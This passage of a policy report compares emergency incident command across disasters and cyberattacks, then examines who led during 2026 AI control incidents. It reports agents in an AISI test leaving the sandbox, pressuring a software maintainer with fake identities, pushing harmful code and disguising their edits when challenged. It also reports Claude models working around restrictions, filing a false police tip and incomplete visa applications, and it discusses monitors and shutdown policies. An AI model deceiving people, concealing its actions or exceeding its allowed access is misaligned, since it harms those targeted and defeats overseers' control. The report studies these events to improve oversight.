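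The 2016 directive also seems to be in force, since CISA still lists it among the policies behind the plan, but a president can replace a directive without publishing the new one. Parts of the 2016 directive are out of date. It makes the White House cybersecurity coordinator, or an equivalent successor, chair of the Cyber Response Group. The first Trump administration abolished the coordinator's post in 2018, and Congress has since created a national cyber director, whose duties include coordinating the response to major attacks. Someone drafting a final plan would have to explain how that director fits with the National Security Council staff and the three leads.

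### The attacks of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 people began launching many more cyberattacks with AI agents. Many used ARTEX, one of several free software frameworks that let AI models search for weaknesses and break in with little human help. People launched these attacks, whereas in other incidents that year AI agents acted without instructions.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, had warned on 3 November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later it confirmed "a marked rise" since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC stressed that attackers were using no new weaknesses, but that AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

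Other governments reached much the same view. CISA and Canada's cyber agency published a guide to the frameworks on 1 December, and Switzerland, Italy and Germany had issued warnings in the week before, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026). Italy described attacks in which one AI agent gave tasks to five others, and said such systems had compromised large numbers of machines within hours. This part of the coordination seems to have worked fairly well, because the agencies gave consistent advice without any of them needing authority over another.

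It was less clear who was leading in Washington. President Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Task Force, named after the administration's official term for all AI, which had promised to protect Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks. But the White House had left CISA out of its public discussions of the group, and experts thought this could hamper its work with infrastructure companies (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). In November the president replaced his national cyber director while CISA still had no permanent head (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*).

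In a letter on 17 November, senators urged the task force to bring together AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators, CISA and other agencies (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). They wrote that the country could not "rely on individual companies to solve a problem that spans the entire digital economy". They addressed the letter to the director of national intelligence, whose office had only a supporting role under the 2016 directive. About a week later, the White House announced a coordinated effort across the government (*President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure*, 2026).

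The most visible part of that effort is Countershift, a 90-day campaign that began on 30 November. The FBI leads it with expertise from CISA and the NSA, and all 55 FBI field offices offer advice to businesses, utilities and local governments (Caputo 2026, *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks*). Much of this is what the directive calls asset response, which is CISA's job. The FBI has good reasons to do it, since it has offices all over the country and sees how intruders get in. But at least two agencies now offer an answer to a utility that asks Monaco's question of 2016. It is unclear whether the government also formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for these attacks.

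The government still depended on victims to tell it what was happening. The task force discussed how infrastructure companies could report attacks in detail without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The law behind cyber information sharing between companies and the government was due to expire in December (Constantin, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, 2026). Federal agencies were victims too, and Otto lists the CIA and the Treasury among the organizations whose recent breaches investigators or reporters had linked to the frameworks.

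On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of campaigns that had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. The bureau announced no arrests and did not say who was responsible (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). It's too early to judge the investigation, but for now the victims' defenses matter more than the pursuit of the attackers.

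Those defenses depend on somebody inside the organization being able to act quickly. The FBI wants to cut the time it takes to warn a victim from hours to minutes, according to Kathy Hsu's FedScoop commentary *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026). A faster warning would be of little use to the analyst Hsu describes, who spots an intruder using a stolen account but doesn't know who can approve disabling it. Colonial's supervisor could stop the whole pipeline without asking the chief executive, and that authority mattered more in the first hour than anything a federal agency did.

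The FBI now advises organizations to contain AI-driven attacks automatically but to keep requiring a person's approval for payments (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). With automatic containment, whoever writes the rule makes the decision in advance, much as officials at the Macondo well agreed on pressure limits before they closed the valves. An organization can choose its most cautious settings for a payroll system and much looser ones for a hospital ward.

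A badly written rule can do damage just as quickly. The FBI's December warning lists 102 internet addresses that attackers had used. The FBI asks organizations to check the addresses before blocking any, because cloud companies may since have reassigned some to innocent customers. A system that automatically blocked the whole list could cut a hospital off from its suppliers, and the hospital, not the FBI, would have to deal with the result.

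## What studies and inquiries say about when incident command works

Nobody commanded the whole response to SolarWinds or to the Colonial Pipeline attack, and it is unclear whether a single commander would have helped, because it is hard to show that command systems make emergencies go better. Sociologists, management scholars and fire officers have been writing about the Incident Command System (ICS) for more than thirty years. Research on ICS tends to be favorable when a single practiced service uses it, but is much more doubtful about large disasters, where strangers have to share the system.

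### Inside one fire department

Researchers who studied one fire department's use of ICS concluded that the system produced organizations that were both reliable and remarkably flexible. They worked inductively, building an explanation from the department's practice instead of testing a theory chosen beforehand. Their conclusion contradicts a long-held view in management theory that bureaucracies do well in stable conditions and badly in unpredictable ones. On paper ICS is a bureaucracy, with fixed posts, standard procedures and a chain of command, so that view implies it should work badly at fires.

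They gave three reasons. Officers could change the structure quickly by adding posts, moving people between roles or letting a junior specialist make the decisions for a while without any change of rank. If a plan failed, they could pull everyone back and start again with a new organization. The department also let crews depart from the usual procedure if this served the objective and didn't endanger anyone else. Finally, officers worked hard to keep a common picture of the fire, mainly by briefing one another whenever the situation or the personnel changed.

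This is good evidence that a strict structure can still be flexible. But it comes from a single department whose members used the system routinely, and there was no similar department without ICS to compare it with.

### An objection from sociology

The American sociologists Russell Dynes, Enrico Quarantelli and Dennis Wenger thought that planners who wanted to run disasters by command misunderstood what happens in them. Decades of field research had found little of the chaos these planners tend to assume, in which victims panic or sit helpless, ordinary organizations fall apart, and somebody has to impose control. Most people behave sensibly, neighbors do much of the early rescue work, and existing organizations carry on with what they know. New groups also form to do jobs that no plan had foreseen, which sociologists call emergence.

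If the research is right, the main problem in a disaster is coordinating many groups that are already at work. A chain of command has no obvious place for a group that formed that morning and reports to nobody. A commander may spend time trying to control the group, or send it away when it is useful.

The objection is strongest against having one commander for a whole stricken city and weaker against having one at a single burning building. California's designers had partly anticipated it by giving a coordination center, which had no commander, the job of setting priorities among fires.

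Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, examined the use of ICS in nine disasters. In all nine, FEMA had sent its Urban Search and Rescue task forces, which look for people trapped in collapsed buildings. ICS worked best when its users belonged to a common community, the tasks were routine for them, and few new groups or practices emerged during the response. Buck and colleagues called it a "partial solution" that imposes order on some parts of a disaster. They thought the government's attempt to organize all disaster management around ICS, through the National Incident Management System (NIMS), would probably not succeed as intended.

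Their conditions fit the Pentagon well, where neighboring fire departments fought a fire on a site they could close off, but hardly fit New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. However, the three conditions tend to occur together, because people who do the same routine work usually know each other, and nine cases are too few to show which matters most. The sample also leans towards collapsed buildings and specialist teams. Buck and colleagues extended their conclusions to disaster reconstruction and prevention, which is a reasonable guess but goes well beyond what evidence from search and rescue can support.

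Moynihan, in *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*, treats ICS as a "hierarchical network", whose members are independent and have no permanent boss in common but accept a chain of command while the emergency lasts. Moynihan used case studies, including Katrina, to work out the conditions under which this arrangement succeeds. The responders to Katrina did not use ICS successfully, yet Moynihan found that none of the later official reviews questioned the basic approach.

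This silence may mean that reviewers looked at the system, found it sound and blamed the people who had not learned it. It may also mean that they never considered an alternative, because a presidential directive had made ICS national policy two years earlier. If reviewers credit the system for every success and blame every failure on poor use of it, no disaster can count as evidence against it.

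### What practitioners answer

Firefighters who defend ICS usually admit its faults. In *It's Not Perfect, But It Does Work*, Schapelhouman thought the 2008 revision of the national system was an improvement on balance, but warned against relying too heavily on online self-study and tests.

Bushman (2012), a battalion chief in Los Angeles, wrote in *Policy Options to Address Crucial Communication Gaps in the Incident Command System* that ICS became almost second nature to firefighters because they used it even for small events. American police took to it less eagerly because they less often need to direct large numbers of officers together in the field. On this account, ICS can work for anyone who practices it enough, and its failures in large disasters are mostly due to poor preparation.

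Practitioners and sociologists both expect ICS to work among people who use it routinely, but they disagree about how many people that could include. Practitioners think training can make it familiar to police officers, hospitals and public works departments. Sociologists argue that a large disaster will always draw in untrained people, some of whom had no idea the day before that they would take part.

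Training so far has reached many people but has probably lacked depth. *Lessons learned the hard way* (Wilson, 2013) reports that 5,095,275 people had taken FEMA's introductory ICS course online by 5 April 2013. Wilson found that critics and supporters generally agreed that poor implementation might be making the system less effective. In Good's 2012 survey, about 81% of respondents said their organizations used the national system exclusively, while 11% said they used a different version of ICS for routine incidents. People in that 11% have to change systems when an incident gets serious, which the California designers had tried to avoid. Good also interviewed nine people, including veterans of the original program, and concluded that organizations often have to be "enticed or forced" into cooperating.

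Much of the favorable evidence comes from the fire service, which invented the system. *The Incident Command System* (Cole, 2000) presents a 25-year evaluation by California practitioners. Cole was then an assistant chief in the state's forestry and fire department. These practitioners knew the system well, but it was also most likely to work for them.

Practitioners have also made criticisms. Bushman thought that communication among responders, and with the public, had gone badly in every major national emergency since 2001. He scored three remedies on a scale: a larger communications unit within logistics, a bigger role for the public information officer, and a new section for all communications directly under the commander. The new section scored highest, though he expected resistance to it. He did not test the proposals at real incidents.

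*The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* (2015) traces how successive revisions simplified the original California system. As officials merged posts, some of the tasks attached to them disappeared, especially in long-range planning and in getting information out, both of which a long and complicated disaster needs. If this history is right, studies of the national system after 2004 examine a somewhat different system from the one the fire agencies had found so useful.

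### How much evidence there is

Jensen and Waugh (2014), in *The United States' Experience with the Incident Command System*, reviewed the history of ICS and the research on its use and effects. They found little evidence that responders consistently used it as designed, or that it solved the common problems of emergency response, and they urgently called for more research. Jensen and Thompson then reviewed how researchers had studied ICS, comparing their theories, samples, methods and results. They described the literature as "scant, but widening". The studies used varied methods, but their results suggested that ICS might be of limited usefulness.

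Researchers using different methods reached roughly the same conclusions, which gives those conclusions some weight. But the first finding weakens the second, because if responders seldom follow the design, their poor results are weak evidence of how well it would work. Still, a system for emergencies has to suit the people who respond to them, so it is also a defect if they don't use it as its designers intended after decades of training.

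Newer research has reached broadly similar conclusions. Williams (2023) interviewed 12 senior responders from four US states for a dissertation covering the fire service, police, emergency management and ambulance services. They said incident command was widely adopted but not fully used. Twelve people can't represent the country, but their answers agree with what Good found a decade earlier.

The Dutch study *Situational incident command in the fire service* used comparative simulation. It proposes changing the present form of command to match how commanders really behave, and adding tools that allow for human error (a "forgiving infrastructure"). Simulation lets researchers repeat an incident while changing how people manage it, which case studies do not. It is a good way to study a commander at a fire, but a governor who refuses to give up his or her troops would be much harder to simulate.

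### Manchester, 2017

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the City Room, a foyer of the Manchester Arena, as a concert was ending. Britain's emergency services had by then had a joint doctrine, JESIP, for about five years. It told commanders to meet quickly at the scene and gave them a shared way of making decisions, according to The Conversation's *What psychology tells us about the failure of the emergency services*. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), a statutory inquiry under the retired judge Sir John Saunders, established what they did instead:

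- 22:31: The bomb exploded. One paramedic worked in the foyer during the next 44 minutes.
- 23:15: Two specialist paramedics joined the first. No others ever came into the foyer to treat the injured.
- 23:39: Rescuers brought out the last living casualty.
- 00:36: The first fire engine arrived.
- 01:16: Greater Manchester Police and the British Transport Police agreed that Greater Manchester Police was the lead agency.
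- 04:15: The strategic commanders of the services held a coordinating meeting.

Police officers, arena staff and members of the public carried the injured out on advertising boards, crowd barriers and tables. Firefighters had proper stretchers and the training to use them, but they reached the arena almost an hour too late to help. Most of the other responders hadn't noticed that the firefighters were missing.

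The responders had the courage to attempt a rescue. Saunders heard from firefighters who were angry and ashamed at having missed it, and he was satisfied that paramedics would have gone in if their commanders had asked. The commanders were cautious about other people's lives, and they lacked the information that would have let them be less so. Armed police had quickly established that there was no gunman in the foyer, and the police commander there thought it was safe enough for unprotected rescuers, but nobody asked him.

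The police duty officer, Inspector Dale Sexton, declared Operation Plato, the plan for responding to an attack by roaming terrorists with guns, without telling the other services. At 00:15 a police commander told one fire officer about the declaration. In the same minute, another fire officer asked his own control room whether the police had declared Operation Plato and was told they had not.

On the night of the Manchester Arena bombing, the police never set up a forward command post where senior officers could meet (Police Professional, *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing*). A fire officer told the inquiry there had been "a massive breakdown in communications" (ITV News, *Arena inquiry*, 2021). The fire service later called its own response "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective" (GMFRS, *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on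 the Manchester Arena Inquiry*). But being in the same room did not guarantee that commanders shared information either. The ambulance service's tactical commander reached police headquarters at 23:12, and within three minutes a police commander had told her that this was a bombing and not a shooting, but she did not learn about Operation Plato until an hour later.

During the hearings, Saunders suggested abandoning JESIP, which had also failed in earlier emergencies. He changed his mind because every witness still thought its principles were the best way to get help to the injured. He instead called for more and better practice, as American practitioners do. His remedy has the same weakness as theirs, since the Manchester services had already held exercises in which similar things went wrong.

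Beyond training, he recommended that national bodies consider how to get commanders to follow the critical decisions of whichever commander is most directly concerned, unless there is a good reason not to. In the foyer this would have meant acting on the police commander's view of the danger. The rule is more definite than an instruction to cooperate, but it wouldn't settle every disagreement, because somebody still has to decide who is most directly concerned.

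Unlike most of the other cases, Manchester has an estimate of what a better response would have changed. With help from medical and blast experts, Saunders concluded that one of the 22 people who died, John Atkinson, would probably have survived. He found a remote possibility that eight-year-old Saffie-Rose Roussos could have survived, and no possibility for the other 20. The estimate is for the whole response, including the medical cover at the arena, so it doesn't isolate the effect of poor command.

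### The cases side by side

The questions of who decides, by what power, over whom, and what happens in a disagreement give a rough way to compare these emergencies.

| Case | Named decision-maker | Legal basis | Whom they could order | If the parties disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire under unified command | None above the joint commanders | A delegation from each agency | One operations chief directs all assigned crews | Each commander usually decides for his or her own area |
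| Sea Empress, 1996 | Unclear | Merchant Shipping Act 1995, which officials did not invoke | The transport secretary could order the owner, master and salvors | Discussion went on while the tide turned |
| British ships in distress since 1999 | The SOSREP | The same act, as amended | Owners, masters, salvors, nearly all harbor masters | The SOSREP decides on the salvage |
| Pentagon, 2001 | A county fire chief, then the FBI | The fire department's responsibility for rescue, and the others' consent | Everyone who joined the command | The fire department decided during the rescue |
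| World Trade Center, 2001 | None over both police and fire | A mayor's directive | Each department, its own people | The mayor's office was to coordinate |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | Several | The Stafford Act, a presidential directive, state law | Each commander, his own force | Nobody outranked both governor and president |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | The federal on-scene coordinator, later with a national commander | Clean Water Act and National Contingency Plan | BP and the responders | The federal official prevailed, if BP had the means to comply |
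| Fukushima, 2011 | The superintendent on site, the prime minister nationally | The 1999 nuclear emergency law and TEPCO's plan | The prime minister could instruct TEPCO | Informal calls often settled it |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | The company, for its own network | Ownership | Its own staff | No federal official could overrule the company under the cyber directive |
| Manchester Arena, 2017 | None over all services | Each service's own powers, with JESIP as guidance | Each commander, his or her own service | No clear rule |

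Putting a named official in charge isn't enough for a response to succeed. Spain had one for the Prestige, and the tanker still sank. Responses without one don't always fail, since fire agencies share command of wildfires with no superior over them and mostly manage. Several other factors recur across the cases.

The most consistent finding is that incident command works better when responders already know one another. Arlington's commanders knew their neighbors, while New York's departments had not learned to work together, and Buck and colleagues found much the same in the nine disasters they studied. The Manchester response suggests that knowing how other services work matters more than knowing the people in them. The services there had a common doctrine and common exercises, but responders still didn't know one another's work well enough to notice that the stretchers were missing.

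Clear law on who decides helps if people know it and use it. Officials at Milford Haven did not use their notice of intervention, the Gulf governors expected to lead although spill law put others in charge, and at Fukushima an informal call about seawater nearly overrode the plant manager. In each case, the legal division of authority was better than the one people were acting on.

A private firm often knows more than the officials who can give it orders, as BP, TEPCO and Colonial did. The power to command doesn't remove this disadvantage, though scientists who could argue with BP's engineers reduced it at the Macondo well. In Manchester, the gap in knowledge was between public services. It was the least excusable of these cases because the services could have closed the gap by asking a question.

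Establishing command early also matters. At the Pentagon, the fire department did so within minutes. In Manchester, two police forces took two hours and 45 minutes to settle which of them was leading, and by then all the surviving casualties had long since left the foyer. But a command set up early can still be in the wrong place. In New York, the South Tower fell on the fire chiefs' command posts.

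The cases differ most in how much time responders had. Rescuers in Manchester had minutes, so what the first officers knew and were willing to do mattered more than who sat at headquarters. At the Macondo well, responders had time to bring in national laboratories and argue over a pressure curve. The cases also differ in how many governments were involved. The SOSREP uses the powers of a single transport secretary, while Katrina involved both a governor and a president.

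None of this evidence isolates the effect of the command structure. The Sea Empress and Napoli accidents happened in the same country, one before and one after the reform of 1999, but the Napoli carried far less oil, and the weather, coast and damage also differed. The 9/11 Commission acknowledged that the responses at the World Trade Center and the Pentagon are hard to compare too.

The effect of incident command is also hard to isolate. Agencies that trust each other are more likely to adopt a common system and to practice it, so a good result may come from the trust, the system or both. A severe disaster breaks radios, floods headquarters and exhausts people, which makes any command system look poor.

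Inquiries also depend on agencies' own accounts. Before the Saunders inquiry began, the chief constable in Manchester had assured an earlier review that the police could show they had told the other services about Operation Plato. He was relying on what his staff had told him, which was wrong. The error was corrected only by a statutory inquiry, which most emergencies never have.

Studies and inquiries mostly cover failures. Admiral Allen said the American oil spill system had worked in thousands of smaller spills. If so, nearly all of that experience is missing from the evidence, and so are the ordinary fires where ICS may do most of its good.

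## Who led in the AI incidents of 2026

The Manchester inquiry could question police officers under oath and correct what their force had told an earlier review. By contrast, most of the public evidence on the AI incidents of 2026 comes from the organizations whose own AI agents caused them. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions itself, such as running code or filling in a web form. An AI control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaks its operator's limits.

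That summer OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organizations, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). Many researchers at these companies thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened. Two cases, one at a British government institute and one at Anthropic, show fairly clearly who noticed, who could stop the agent and who heard about it.

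### Three days at the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science and technology department, tests what new AI models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). In late July it was comparing two simulated computer networks that agents try to break into, using 122 runs across seven models. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet so they had the same means as a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests.

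In 10 of the 122 runs, agents left the exercise and acted against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and 2 by an OpenAI model. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that several attempts nearly succeeded and that only alert people stopped them.

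The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff got an alert about data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test started reading the agent's records within minutes and soon found the proposed code. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and cut off internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

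AISI could act this fast because it had designed the test, controlled the machines and employed the people who understood both. It didn't need permission from Anthropic, OpenAI or a minister. But in the 2010 Gulf oil spill, the Coast Guard had the authority while BP had the equipment and the engineers.

The three days before the alert are more worrying. AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, and its general security system detected the agent only because of the unusual traffic. Outsiders already had some of the evidence. Somebody publicly challenged the code before the runs ended, and the agent responded by editing its earlier activity to look harmless. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment. But these people presumably had no way of knowing that the code came from a British government test, so they could not have warned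 the one organization able to stop the agent.

Stopping the runs also didn't remove the messages and accounts the agent had left on GitHub, the website where programmers share and review code. Other agents in the exercise had found and used them. AISI could not delete them on its own, so it worked with GitHub to remove them and notify the users the agent had contacted. Britain splits shipping emergencies in much the same way, with one official responsible for stopping the leak and others for cleaning the shore, but it assigns those jobs in advance, while AISI and GitHub worked out theirs during the incident.

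AISI told GitHub about the incident before publishing its account, which was public by 6 August, nine days after the alert. It also contacted other affected parties and planned a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An outside review matters because AISI was the operator that caused the incident, the investigator and a part of the government. AISI was fairly frank about its own mistakes, acknowledging that it had not told the agents to leave real people alone and that faulty instructions in some runs had led agents to believe that the task had no solution within the rules.

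Better instructions might not have been enough, though. AISI replayed the scenario in a follow-up study published on 23 October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model, when asked separately, often answered that attacking would be harmful. Whoever is in charge of such a test therefore needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on its cooperation.

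### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

Anthropic found some of its incidents only by looking for them afterwards. It scanned 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found four models that had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. Anthropic said the instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. The models then acted against real systems. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four cases.

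This arrangement divided responsibility awkwardly, because the partner had built the environment while Anthropic supplied the models and had the transcripts. Either could probably have cut the connection if it had noticed the problem, but Anthropic had to search for the incidents, which suggests that neither noticed. Anthropic said it had notified all the affected parties.

On 9 October Anthropic published another set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The cases included 20 incomplete visa applications. In July another Claude model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

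The police had marked the tip as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, which the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic described the impact of all these actions as minimal, which seems right for the tip, but mostly because the police ignored it. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or brought suspicion on an innocent person.

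Nobody was in charge of this incident for two months because nobody knew about it. Anthropic could have ended the test in seconds but hadn't seen the tip. The police had seen it but had no reason to connect it with an AI company. AISI's agent had produced odd traffic, whereas a completed form on a public website looks like normal use. Much as with SolarWinds, a commander could have done little before somebody detected the problem.

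Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It made that decision itself, and the step was drastic because some tests presumably need the internet to be realistic. It also built a system to detect when a model aggressively tries to probe or escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the system blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

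The new system can act without asking first, like the safety officer at a wildfire. It suits agents better than an ordinary chain of command because an agent can act many times while a manager reads a message. But it reacts to escape attempts and unexpected access, so an agent that is allowed to use the internet and fills in the wrong form might not trigger it. That may be why Anthropic also suspended internet access.

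### Companies that notify each other

GitHub's work with AISI is the clearest case that summer of two organizations handling an AI incident together. They cooperated by agreement, and each controlled its own systems. AISI also worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation. Every party wanted the agent stopped and the fake accounts gone, so they had little to argue about. Cooperation would have been harder if AISI had wanted to keep an account open to study what the agent had done and GitHub had wanted to delete it.

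Developers have also turned to a small group of outside organizations. According to CyberScoop, critics complained that Anthropic and OpenAI relied too heavily on little-known nonprofits and research organizations, such as METR and Redwood Research, to test their models and respond to incidents such as a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They asked why the developers didn't use established incident response firms. The complaint is reasonable for cleaning up a hacked network, which those firms have done many times. But working out why a model did something is a different skill, and few security firms have it. A good response to a large incident would probably need both kinds of specialist, and someone would have to decide whose advice to follow.

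Some large companies have decided internally who leads in an AI incident. Slides from Google about its response to AI crises describe a central hub that holds all the information on a critical incident and keeps the single authoritative record of it. The hub also runs the communication channels, notifies executives and organizes the tactical response. It resembles the planning section of a wildfire command with part of the commander's job added, but it can only organize Google's own staff.

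The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency that writes the government's guidance on incident response, held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. After a summer of incidents, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, still listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the work to be done. "SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence.

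### The Super Intelligence Force

NIST's slides for the same workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), separate reporting from response. Reporting means formally notifying a designated government body, but a report doesn't give officials any power over the incident. Most of what governments did about AI incidents in 2026 concerned reporting.

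President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, on 4 October. Its job is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). Coordination leaves each member with its own powers, as it does for the cyber groups under the 2016 directive. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI, which ends on 12 February 2027 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

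Jay Clayton, Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael lead the task force. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chair. Michael, an undersecretary of defense, is a vice chair. He is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its rules) and other problems, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Stan describes the visa applications as the task force's first case. In the week of its first meeting, the leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

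It's unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning. The first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. Clayton said the task force was building on an accord that AI chief executives had signed with the president in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". A court cannot enforce a moral commitment. On 3 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. That may improve detection, but auditors usually work before or after an emergency, not during one.

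The government still has some leverage. The Defense Department buys AI services and can switch suppliers, and a company that embarrasses the president may have trouble getting its next license or merger approved. The Federal Trade Commission can investigate companies for unfair or deceptive practices. These measures can punish a company later, but none of them lets an official on the task force order a developer to switch off an agent during an incident.

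Putting the reporting system under a defense official makes some sense, since the department has staff on duty at all hours and can handle secrets. But a company whose agent breaks into a hospital's network would also have reason to call the FBI and CISA, which lead on cyberattacks under the 2016 directive. Geller noted that the task force's plans left out CISA. The national cyber director, who was to run the working group on the accord with Clayton, has since lost his post. Companies that must report an incident quickly need a single contact that will still be in place after February.

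### Ten voluntary practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026, comes closer to the problem. It is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, which describes AISI and Anthropic well. Its ten practices cover an incident from preparation through detection, response, recovery and reporting.

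Several of these recommendations would have applied directly to the July test. Operators should restrict an agent's network access to approved addresses where possible and route it through a monitored gateway. They should use single-use machines and limit communication among agents, so that one agent can't leave notes for the next. They should also write a policy that sets responses to defined scenarios, enforce it automatically, and build ways to quickly block or stop an agent. A channel for reports from outsiders would have given the software maintainer somewhere to write, if the maintainer could work out whose agent it was.

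The guidance is voluntary, so each company decides who can shut an agent down. CyberScoop reported that the agencies want companies to adopt "shut down policies" for taking a model or a test offline, and want executives, after hearing about the risks, to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. That is good advice for restarting but more doubtful for pausing. AISI's staff stopped everything within an hour, and having to find an executive first would have slowed them down. The Colonial Pipeline supervisor who could stop the line alone is a better model. A company could let any engineer on duty stop an agent and require an executive's signature to start it again.

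The agencies also warn companies against relying only on other AI systems to watch and restrain the models they test. Chris Painter, METR's president, had told Congress earlier in October that developers now relied almost entirely on AI for this because there were too many records for people to read. CyberScoop's experts favored a mixture of people, technical controls and AI monitors. An AI monitor will often be the first to detect a problem, so companies have to decide what it may do before a person looks. It can safely end a test on its own, but stopping an agent that is halfway through moving money or running a customer's machinery is riskier, and a person who knows the customer should probably have a say.

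Parnes (2026) argued in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. One of the ten practices calls for companies to coordinate with affected parties, and another calls for them to notify the government. But a police department that receives a false tip can't demand either, and it may never learn that it was a victim unless the company chooses to look. The guidance can help a careful company behave well, but it does nothing about companies that are careless.

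The definitions affect who leads. According to NIST, NSA and CISA, an agent's actions are "uninstructed" only if neither its operator nor an attacker directed them. If a criminal has hijacked the agent with hidden instructions, the event is an ordinary cyberattack, and the FBI starts looking for the attacker. If nobody hijacked it, there is no attacker to find, and the developer's engineers are the most useful people. In the first hours, responders may not know which it is. An event can also fit both categories, because an agent acting on its own can break into somebody's network. If it instead makes an unauthorized payment or moves a machine, the federal plan for cyberattacks may not apply.

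Under the guidance, companies should score each incident's severity, but it leaves the scoring system for future work. Federal cyber officials have had a zero-to-five scale for years. Until AI control incidents have a similar scale, each company will decide for itself which ones are serious enough to wake someone up or tell the government.

### California's channel for reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office must also provide a way for the public to report incidents. Large developers that fail to report face civil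 penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The Office of Emergency Services knows more about shared command than almost any other agency, since it was one of the two state partners in the program that created ICS. Under the 2025 act, however, its job is to receive reports, and it can't order a developer to stop a model. The attorney general's penalties come afterwards.

The threshold is also high. Under the act, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if the model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A false police tip or 20 unfinished visa applications would almost certainly not qualify. Neither would the attempt on the software project, in which an agent operated by AISI deceived strangers rather than its developer.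 The legislature had reason to set a high threshold, since many trivial reports could bury a serious one. But an emergency office would want to know about near misses like those of 2026 before a worse incident.

A November 2026 proposal would let California order a shutdown. The state now receives reports, and the new power would bring its role closer to that of the British official for ships in distress. A useful order would have to specify what to shut down, because ending one test affects almost nobody, while switching off a widely used model could stop hospitals and businesses that depend on it. The state would also need people who could judge, within about an hour, whether the company's own response was good enough. The machines may be in Virginia or Ireland, where California's officials couldn't go and turn them off, though the state could punish a California-based company for leaving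 them running.

### The European Union, China and Britain

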